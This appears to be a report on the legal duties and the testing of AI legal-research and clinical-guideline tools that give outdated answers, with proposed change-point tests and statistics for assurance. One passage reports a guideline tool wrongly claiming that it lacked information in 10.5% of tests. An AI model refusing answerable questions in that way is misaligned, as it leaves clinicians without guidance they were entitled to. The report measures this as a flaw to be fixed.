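The EU Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis, treatment, prediction or prognosis. If doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess the manufacturer before sale. The regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. A guideline assistant that avoids regulation in the United States may therefore need certification in Europe.

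Manufacturers must also monitor their devices after sale and keep the clinical evaluation, which is the evidence that a device works safely, up to date throughout the device's life. They must judge risks against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". New guidelines change the state of the art, so a manufacturer whose device keeps giving superseded advice would struggle to defend its evaluation. These duties are probably the strongest binding protection against outdated answers in either law or medicine. However, they do not require manufacturers to break down test results by when the guidance changed, so a manufacturer could report one overall accuracy score that hides errors on recently changed advice.

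The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare, so a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot may not be using a regulated device. Programs that only store documents or run simple searches are usually outside the regulation too.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) groups these duties under governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and monitoring. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment of it, as it does for most decision-support products that count as devices.

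The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Time is not on that list, though a regulator could reasonably treat the period of treatment as part of the context. The Act does not require developers to report results by year. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

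None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and justice, and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. A model trained before the amendment would probably give a compliance officer the old dates.

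Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template asks for the latest date of data collection. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The date helps a hospital or law firm identify later changes, but models often also have poor knowledge of guidelines issued shortly before that date.

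### Clinical safety in the English NHS

The National Health Service in England has one clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee a hazard log and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, but software that is one must also meet UK device law.

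These standards can deal with outdated advice better than a general duty of accuracy can. A developer might record "the tool recommends a withdrawn drug" as a hazard and control it by checking for new guidelines every week. The hospital might add that it updates its copy of the guidelines only once a month. But neither standard names outdated advice as a hazard, so the protection depends on someone thinking to record it. The log, like the archive, may be incomplete if nobody noticed that a society had issued a new edition.

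### Tools for judges and tools for law firms

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The same research tool can therefore be high-risk when a court uses it but not when a law firm does. The Commission took this view in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes tools used by lawyers because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority.

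The European Commission notes that its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act's wording supports the guidelines' reading, so a court would need a strong reason to extend the Act to ordinary legal research tools.

Under the draft, having a person check the output does not by itself take a system out of Annex III, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For systems used by judges, the EU treats human review as a safeguard in addition to the developer's duties. In American device law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation is one of the conditions that can exempt the software from regulation as a device.

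Because of the exclusion, tools for the most common legal uses can be sold without prior approval. Lawyers who use research tools to advise clients or draft briefs have to rely on the general law and their own professional rules.

### What American lawyers certify

In American law, the most direct binding duty to check that cited law is current falls on the person who signs a court document. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that person certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are supported by "existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may openly cite an overruled case and argue that the court should revive it, but breaches the rule by presenting the case as good law without checking. The court fined the lawyer in *Bunce* under this rule.

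Existing law includes older statutes that still govern past events, so an argument that applies the current tax rate to a 2018 profit governed by an earlier rate lacks the support the rule requires. The rule also covers later advocacy. A lawyer whose precedent is overturned after filing has not breached the rule by filing, but should not keep relying on the case at a hearing.

Rule 11 also makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' breaches, except in exceptional circumstances. A court cannot fine a represented client for the lawyer's bad legal argument, but the client can still lose the case. The rule applies to people without lawyers too, though courts make allowance for their circumstances.

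Professional ethics rules add a duty of candour. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must disclose binding authority that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse if the other side has not done so. A lawyer who finds that a later decision overruled a precedent must therefore disclose that decision. A lawyer who never checked does not breach this rule, because it requires knowledge, but may breach the separate duty of competence.

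The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how the association's model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and the model rules bind lawyers only in the form each state has adopted. The opinion warns that limited or outdated training data can make a tool unreliable, and it advises lawyers to verify output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a sample of contracts may not need to read every contract. Sampling would be risky for changing law, because a sample of questions about stable rules would not reveal that the tool ignores amendments.

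Some American judges have added their own orders on AI use. In 2023, Judge Baylson of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania began requiring lawyers to disclose the use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation as accurate. This helps against invented cases, but a lawyer could honestly certify the citation of an overruled case as accurate. Rule 11's reference to existing law is the better test for outdated law. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule but decided against it in 2024, leaving lawyers under their ordinary duties.

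### What courts expect in England and Wales

English professional rules differ in how far they require lawyers to search for relevant law. Barristers must take reasonable steps to ensure that the court has all relevant decisions and legislation before it, which includes checking whether a later case has overruled a precedent. Under their own code, solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant authorities they are aware of. They must also provide a competent service, so not knowing about an authority may not excuse them.

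In *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases involving invented authorities, the High Court held in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also warned the people who run firms and barristers' chambers that in future it would ask whether they had taken practical steps to prevent misuse. The reasoning applies equally to outdated law, although neither case involved it. A firm that buys a research tool with no way to check whether old authorities are still good law may have to explain that decision.

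The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns that information from AI may be out of date and that models' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and "historic" law. It advises judges against using AI for legal research they cannot verify, and recommends a final check against "maintained authoritative legal sources". Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue in their name.

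The guidance also lists signs that a party may have used AI, such as unfamiliar cases, American spelling and submissions that do not fit the judge's general understanding of the law. A submission in British spelling that correctly cited an overruled English case would show only the last of these signs, and only if the judge knew the case had been overruled.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents in October 2026. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the council wants responsibility to stay with lawyers and their regulators. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in ordinary written arguments, provided the document names the person who takes professional responsibility for it. A new practice direction would bring together the existing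 rules on accuracy, verification and sanctions.

Under the council's proposals, expert witnesses would have to declare their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. In a negligence claim over treatment in 2015, for example, the other side could then ask whether the expert's tool had used that year's guidelines. The proposals are only recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction. The council also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, who are responsible for their own documents.

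### Can the developer be liable?

Courts sanction the people who file a document, and the model's developer is not normally a party to the case. A law firm may be able to recover its loss from the developer under their contract, depending on what the developer promised and how far the contract limits liability. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has consulted on a legal statement about liability for AI harms. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) reviews the statement for practising lawyers. Such a statement can influence judges but does not bind them.

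The EU is about to make it easier to claim compensation for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require an injured person to prove negligence. A developer that controls a product's updates can be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss, so it might help a patient who received a withdrawn drug but not a client who overpaid tax.

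Even the patient's claim would be uncertain, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who was injured after following a printed health tip that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a superseded recommendation is also just incorrect information. The patient could reply that the software selected the advice for her and should have selected the newer version. No court appears to have decided this question.

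### Regulating the product or the practitioner

Regulators oversee some medical products before use, while the legal profession relies mainly on lawyers' duty to check what a tool tells them. This difference is clearest in Europe. In the United States, a tool that presents guidelines to doctors can be exempt from device regulation because the doctor is supposed to review its advice, much as a lawyer would.

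Checking the product is most justified where the user cannot easily detect an error and the harm may be permanent. A developer can test a tool once on thousands of questions tied to specific dates, while a doctor sees only the answers for their own patients. Without a common archive of guidelines, each doctor would also have to repeat a difficult search. However, approval can delay updates as well as bad products, and a certificate based on last year's guidelines is little evidence that this year's advice is reliable unless someone keeps testing.

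Supporters of the legal approach can point out that the right version often depends on facts that the lawyer knows and no developer has, such as when the client signed the contract, whether a transitional provision applies and which events are in dispute. Opposing lawyers and judges are a further check. The duty also applies whatever tool the lawyer used, including a general chatbot that no product rule covers, and the threat of a fine works without a regulator having to keep up with every new model.

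That further check exists only in litigation. Nobody on the other side reads a private tax opinion or a will before it takes effect, and an error in one may not surface for years. Even in court, the duty works only if the person who signs can check, and many people without a lawyer or a citator cannot.

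## What should a developer have to show before deployment?

Many users cannot tell whether an answer is out of date, so much of the checking has to happen before they get the tool. In industries where a failure can kill, engineers often set out their evidence in an assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes this as a structured, auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety. The developer starts from one broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the method to the most capable AI systems. It cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard notation.

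For a legal or clinical tool, the broad claim could be that it gives the correct answer for the reference date or makes clear that it cannot. Each narrower claim in the table addresses a failure seen in experiments. The third column matters most, because without it a developer could collect only favourable tests.

| Claim | Test | Result that defeats the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds the reference date or asks for it | Questions with a stated date, an implied date, several dates or none | It applies today's rule to a past event without saying so | Inferred |
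| It applies the right version on both sides of a change point | The change-point test | More failed items than the limit set in advance | Partly published |
| It gives stable answers on different days | The same dated questions, repeated over several weeks | An answer changes with no retroactive change or correction to explain it | Partly published |
| It shows the date of its source | Comparison of the displayed dates with the archive | A missing or wrong date, or a superseded source shown as current | Published |
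| It declines when its sources end too early | An archive frozen before a known change, and questions about later dates | A confident answer from the old text | Partly published |
| It takes in changes within a stated time | A log of when each change took effect and when the tool's answer changed | A change that arrives late or never | Inferred |

"Inferred" marks a requirement that follows from the experiments rather than from a published framework. The FDA already recommends showing the date or version of a guideline. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review that proposes a governance framework, lists obsolescence among the particular risks of these models and calls for tying their answers to versioned, authoritative sources. The requirement to test both sides of a change is inferred from the Chinese and French results.

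The fifth claim needs a limit. Every archive is at least a few hours old, so a tool that declined whenever the reference date was later than its last update would decline every question about today. A workable rule is that the tool answers, and states the date to which its archive is complete, if the gap between the last update and the reference date is no longer than the promised update time. If the gap is longer, or the developer knows of a change missing from the archive, the tool should decline and point to the current source.

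A tool can also refuse to answer too often. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the British medicines and devices regulator on a workshop in February 2025, describes SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions from national guidelines. In 333 tests it made no major error of the kind that could mislead a clinical decision, while GPT-4o made six in 80. But in 35 tests (10.5%) SmartGuideline wrongly said that it lacked the information, which GPT-4o never did. The company has since worked to reduce these refusals. A tool that refused every question would pass a test of the fifth claim, so the developer has to report wrongful refusals alongside the results of that test.

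### The change-point test

The second claim matters most. To test it, a developer can take a real amendment, overruling or guideline revision and ask the same question with a reference date just before the change, with one just after it, and with no date. The developer then asks about a neighbouring rule that did not change, with each of the two reference dates. The tool passes the item only if all five answers are right.

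| | Statute: form of a German tenant's objection to a termination notice | Precedent: *Chevron* | Cancer staging: 3.5 cm lung tumour, spread to several lymph nodes in the middle of the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | Emailed on 20 December 2024: invalid | Brief filed in May 2024 relies on it for deference to agencies: good law | Diagnosed in December 2024: stage IIIA |
| Just after | Emailed on 20 January 2025: valid | Brief filed in July 2024: overruled | Diagnosed in January 2025: stage IIIB |
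| No date | Valid if emailed since 1 January 2025 | Overruled in June 2024 | Stage IIIB under the rules since January 2025 |
| Control, on both dates | Landlord's own termination notice sent by email: invalid | Cited for its holding on the Clean Air Act: still usable | Same tumour without any spread: stage IB |

A tool that applies today's rule to everything fails the first row, and a tool that missed the change fails the second. The control catches the cruder error of extending the change to rules it didn't affect. For example, a model may have learned that German tenancy law relaxed its signature requirements in 2025 and wrongly conclude that a landlord can now give notice by email.

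Five answers also make guessing much less useful, because the chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 32, or 3%. But a tool that gets each answer right 99% of the time, independently, would pass only 95% of items, so the developer should also report the error rate per answer.

Before testing, the developer should set a rule for marking answers to undated questions. A present-tense question should get the current answer and the date from which it applies. If the question mentions a client's old contract or a past operation without a year, the model should ask for the date. Asking for a date the question already contains counts as a failure.

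The tester also has to vary the right date. For a precedent, that is usually the day of filing, since an overruling normally applies to earlier events too. The answer does not always change on the day a text takes effect. South Korea raised its size limits for small and medium-sized companies in September 2025, but a company's status for a given year depends on facts from the period before. Bae found 44 listed companies between the old and new limits, and none had changed its status in its report for 2025. A test that required a new answer the day after the change would have marked the correct answer wrong. Tests on clinical guidelines should also allow some delay, because a doctor who follows the old edition for a few days after an update has hardly made an error.

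Questions about a change to a single figure are the easiest to write, but a test made only of those would be too easy. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a legal benchmark, covers seven kinds of relation between legal texts, including repeal by a later law that never mentions the earlier one, correction of an erroneous threshold, and extension of an expiring law, which it tests on a boundary date. A clinical test needs to include revisions that change only the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it applies to, because Qwen3-4B's answers most often contained outdated advice after revisions of these kinds.

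### Who writes the answers, and what it costs

A developer who writes both the tool and the answer key may misread a provision the same way in both. Bae argues that the key should come from someone who did not interpret the provisions for the tool. When he graded the models' programs against the companies' disclosures instead of his own reading, the advantage of his retrieval method shrank for three of the four models, though partly because of how he had set up the comparison. For most legal questions, the nearest substitute for such disclosures is a court decision. Where none exists, a second expert can answer the questions without seeing the first expert's key, and the developer can drop any questions they disagree on or accept both answers.

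Good test questions are expensive to produce. Prior and colleagues discarded more than half of their 697 machine-written questions, often because the amendment had changed only the wording or because one question contained several. At their acceptance rate, a developer would need about 670 drafts to get 300 usable questions. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each draft, that takes roughly 170 hours, not counting the time to write the controls. A large vendor can easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to. A shared test set run by a professional body would be cheaper for everyone.

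Another objection is the amount of paperwork. *LLMs as Judges* notes that assurance cases often fill several hundred pages, which few buyers will read. But a case limited to dates needs only six claims, with a test report for each. Suppliers to the English NHS already keep a hazard log, in which NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires them to track each hazard from detection to monitoring, and they can list outdated advice there as a hazard. Makers of legal tools would be starting from nothing, so the objection is stronger for them.

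### How many items are enough?

A tool that fails 1% of items has a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing 300 independent items in a row. A tester who sees no failures in 300 such items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit for any test without failures by dividing three by the number of items. SmartGuideline made no major errors in 333 tests, so the limit on its major error rate is about 0.9%, provided that the tests were independent and resemble what doctors ask. The published results do not separate questions about recently revised guidelines, so the limit may not hold for them.

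One failure in 300 items raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. To allow one failure and still claim a bound of 1%, the tester needs about 474 items. Requiring zero failures would also reject many good tools, since a tool that fails only 0.5% of items would pass a 300-item test just 22% of the time.

A developer whose tool fails the test may be tempted to try again with a new set of items. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean result on one set of 300 items, but a 22% chance of at least one clean result on five sets. Developers should therefore decide the number of items, permitted failures and attempts before the first run. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, written for public health chatbots and tried on a text-messaging service for people giving up smoking, calls for thresholds set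 in advance and a record of the decision.

The word "independent" does a lot of work in these sums. If a tool has never taken in an amendment, it will probably fail every question about it, and ten questions about one amendment are then worth little more than one. A standard correction is:

effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of questions per amendment, and ρ the correlation between the results on two questions about the same amendment, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). The table applies the formula to a tool that failed none of 300 questions about 30 amendments.

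| Correlation | Effective items | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The German questions would hold up fairly well, because only 39 of the 312 share an amendment with another question. The Chinese benchmark covers only one legal change, the arrival of the Civil Code, using judgments from before and after it. It is an excellent test of that transition, but a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model handles an amendment that parliament passed last month.

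There may not be 300 recent, independent changes to test. The Thai parliament has passed 567 amending or repealing acts since 2002, or about 23 a year, although one act can change many sections. Prior and colleagues found too few German amendments after November 2024 to write questions that combine several provisions. For a narrow tool, such as one for heart failure, it is better to test every changed recommendation in the field. That removes the sampling error for past changes but does not show how the tool will handle the next edition.

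A 1% failure rate is also not safe in itself. If a tool answers 10,000 questions a day and 5% of them depend on a rule that has changed, a 1% failure rate on those 500 questions means five outdated answers a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers are about. The developer should set separate limits for errors that could do lasting harm, so that answers about a withdrawn drug are not held to the same limit as answers about a revised checklist.

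The same arithmetic applies to stability. Twenty identical answers to one question show only that a different answer comes up less than about 14% of the time. Comparing the answers to 300 dated questions across two days gives a better bound on the average rate across questions, but it could miss a few very unstable ones.

### What a late update costs

Even a perfect score describes the tool on the day of the test. After the next change, the tool gives outdated answers until someone updates it. The number at risk is:

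answers at risk = questions per day × share that depend on the change × days of delay

Take the tool with 10,000 questions a day, and suppose that one question in 2,000 depends on a particular amendment.

| Delay | Answers at risk from one change | In a year with 100 such changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 500 |
| 7 days | 35 | 3,500 |
| 30 days | 150 | 15,000 |

These answers could be wrong, but not all of them would harm someone, because some users will notice the error and others will be asking about events before the change. The share is a guess, and it is probably too low for the first weeks, when lawyers ask about a new rule because it is new.

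With monthly updates, a change is delayed by 15 days on average and 30 at most. Delays at different stages add up, so a developer's promise of weekly updates covers only part of the total delay. If the official publisher needs five days to consolidate a statute, the developer updates weekly and the hospital or firm installs updates monthly, a change can take 42 days to reach the user.

The update delay could be zero for most statutes, because parliament publishes them before they take effect and a versioned archive can store the future text with its start date. Court decisions that overrule precedent come without such notice. A drug approval may also be withdrawn without notice, but the developer can block the old recommendation within hours and rewrite the answer later. A single promised update time for all changes would therefore be too slow for some or needlessly expensive for others.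 The promise should also name the sources the developer monitors, because the developer can't incorporate a guideline revision it doesn't know about.

### Test sets go out of date too

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the answers in the tests' answer keys no longer matched. On 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the test, a model gave the current answer and was marked wrong. This affected GPT-4o-mini most on four of the five tests, so an outdated answer key can lower the score of a model with more current knowledge.

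Age alone probably doesn't explain the 64% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019, because TriviaQA, which is two years older, had 37%. In a manual check, the answers the search software extracted matched the evidence it had found only about 90% of the time, so some of the "outdated" answers were presumably still right. Even the lower figures are worrying. In medicine, experts found that fewer than half of MedGUIDE's lung cancer answers still agreed with current guidance.

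Few legal benchmarks test whether a model uses the right version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 and found that only ten state the date of the statute text they used. They also report that none grades a model on the version of the law, but the audit includes at least two that do, the Chinese benchmark by Huang and colleagues and the German study. Both date from 2026, and 39 of the 53 are older. A developer who cites a high score on one of those 39 has shown little about how the model handles dates.

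The change-point test goes out of date more slowly because four of its five answers have fixed dates. The answer for 20 December 2024 will be the same in 2030 unless someone changes the law retroactively or finds a mistake in the answer key. Only the undated answer needs rechecking whenever the provision changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues earlier avoided stale answers in a tax benchmark by using only rulings that matched the current code, which left them with 50 questions. A benchmark that records the date and version of each answer can also include the rulings they left out.

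Another weakness of published questions is that developers can train on them. In the new Thai benchmark, the 500 test cases are secret, 498 similar ones are published for practice and 672 are held in reserve. New amendments avoid this problem too, because no existing model can have been trained on them. A developer who adds each amendment to the test on the day it takes effect also measures the update delay.

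### When to test again

Khozam (2025), a pharmacist at a London hospital trust, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that the health service's safety standards suit fixed, predictable programs and not AI. Khozam says the standards assume that software behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks and that the product in use matches the one tested. The last assumption fails most clearly for a tool built on another company's model, because the model can change after the tool is tested.

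Pinning, or requesting a dated version of the model, is a sensible start. It is weak evidence by itself that the model will stay the same, because the dated names that Ristea and Mavroudis tested returned dozens of different configuration codes. A developer can add a short daily check. With 30 well-chosen questions, the check has a 96% chance of including at least one failure if an unannounced change breaks 10% of answers, but only a 26% chance if it breaks 1%. The developer therefore still has to run the full test at regular intervals.

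A developer should repeat the full test for every planned change of model. In *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service asks whether a plan agreed in advance with the regulator could cover a swap from Claude 3.7 to 4.6 in a tool that summarises patient records. In a tool that answers questions tied to a particular date, such a swap can replace staleness with newer-law bias. A retest that covered only current law would miss that bias and record an improvement.

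Participants in a second workshop, in February 2026, also worried about many small changes adding up and agreed that cumulative change needs to be monitored, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. If each update may score half a point below the previous version, ten updates can lower the score by five points without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the first approved one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total decline. This specific comparison is an inference, not something the participants agreed on.

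The same report acknowledges that reassessing even limited changes can slow improvements. This is a serious objection for time-sensitive answers, because the old version keeps giving outdated advice during the review. In the example above, a four-week review of one amendment would put another 140 answers at risk. Developers can address this by treating the archive and the model separately. Adding a dated text to a versioned archive needs only a quick automatic check that the system retrieves the new version for new dates and the old version for old ones. Developers can hold back a new model until the full test is done, while the old model keeps running with the updated archive. Tools that store knowledge in the model through further training cannot separate the two, which is a reason to prefer retrieval for rules that change often.

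### Watching the tool in use

Test questions are tidier than real ones. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, concludes that the evidence for these systems still comes mainly from benchmarks and simulations, with few studies in clinical work. Before release, a developer can run the tool on real questions without showing users the answers, and have experts grade a sample. Of these tests, only this one would show how often users leave out the date.

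After release, the tool should record the reference date it used for each answer, along with the source version, the model version and the date of the archive. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends a similar record that includes which model acted and survives updates and replacements. Without such a record, a developer who discovers a missed amendment can fix future answers but can't list the ones already affected or warn the people who received them. These records contain confidential facts about clients and patients, so the hospital or firm may have to keep them itself.

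Incident reports are a useful supplement but a poor measure of safety. The first MHRA workshop recommended that developers set acceptable error levels before approval and monitor them afterwards. It also noted that many clinicians don't know that Britain's Yellow Card scheme, best known for side effects of medicines, takes reports about software and AI. Even doctors who know this can report only the errors they notice. If users recognise and report one outdated answer in 100, the 150 in the earlier example would produce one or two reports, so a month without reports would be little evidence that the answers were up to date. Regular expert review of a random sample of answers can find errors that users miss.

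The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool and to name the people responsible for monitoring it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. The guidance also covers reporting safety events, but it is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certificate that covers a hospital's governance but does not certify any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore be using a tool that nobody has tested on guidelines issued last year.

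### Compared with an unaided professional

Professionals who work without AI also give outdated answers. If unaided lawyers rely on outdated law in 5% of their answers to time-sensitive questions and a tool does so in 2%, withholding the tool until it reaches 1% would harm clients. This is a fair objection to any absolute threshold, and a developer can address it in an assurance case by comparing the tool with unaided professionals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments among the types a developer can use.

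But both percentages are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often professionals working without a language model give outdated answers, so a developer who makes this argument has to supply the comparison. The developer could use the change-point test, with lawyers or doctors answering the same items using their usual citators and guidelines. A study needs nearly 600 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 2%.

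The developer should also test professionals using the tool rather than the tool alone, because a client receives the work of a lawyer who has seen the tool's answer and may have trusted it too much. The useful trial compares professionals who have the tool with professionals who don't, and counts the outdated answers that remain in each group's final work.

Even if a tool made errors as often as lawyers do, the risks would differ. A thousand lawyers working separately make different mistakes, and an opponent or colleague who knows the current rule may catch one. A tool that doesn't reflect an amendment gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, including the lawyer on the other side. But the developer can correct the tool for all its users in an afternoon, and no one can correct a thousand lawyers that quickly. How much this helps depends on how soon the developer discovers the error.
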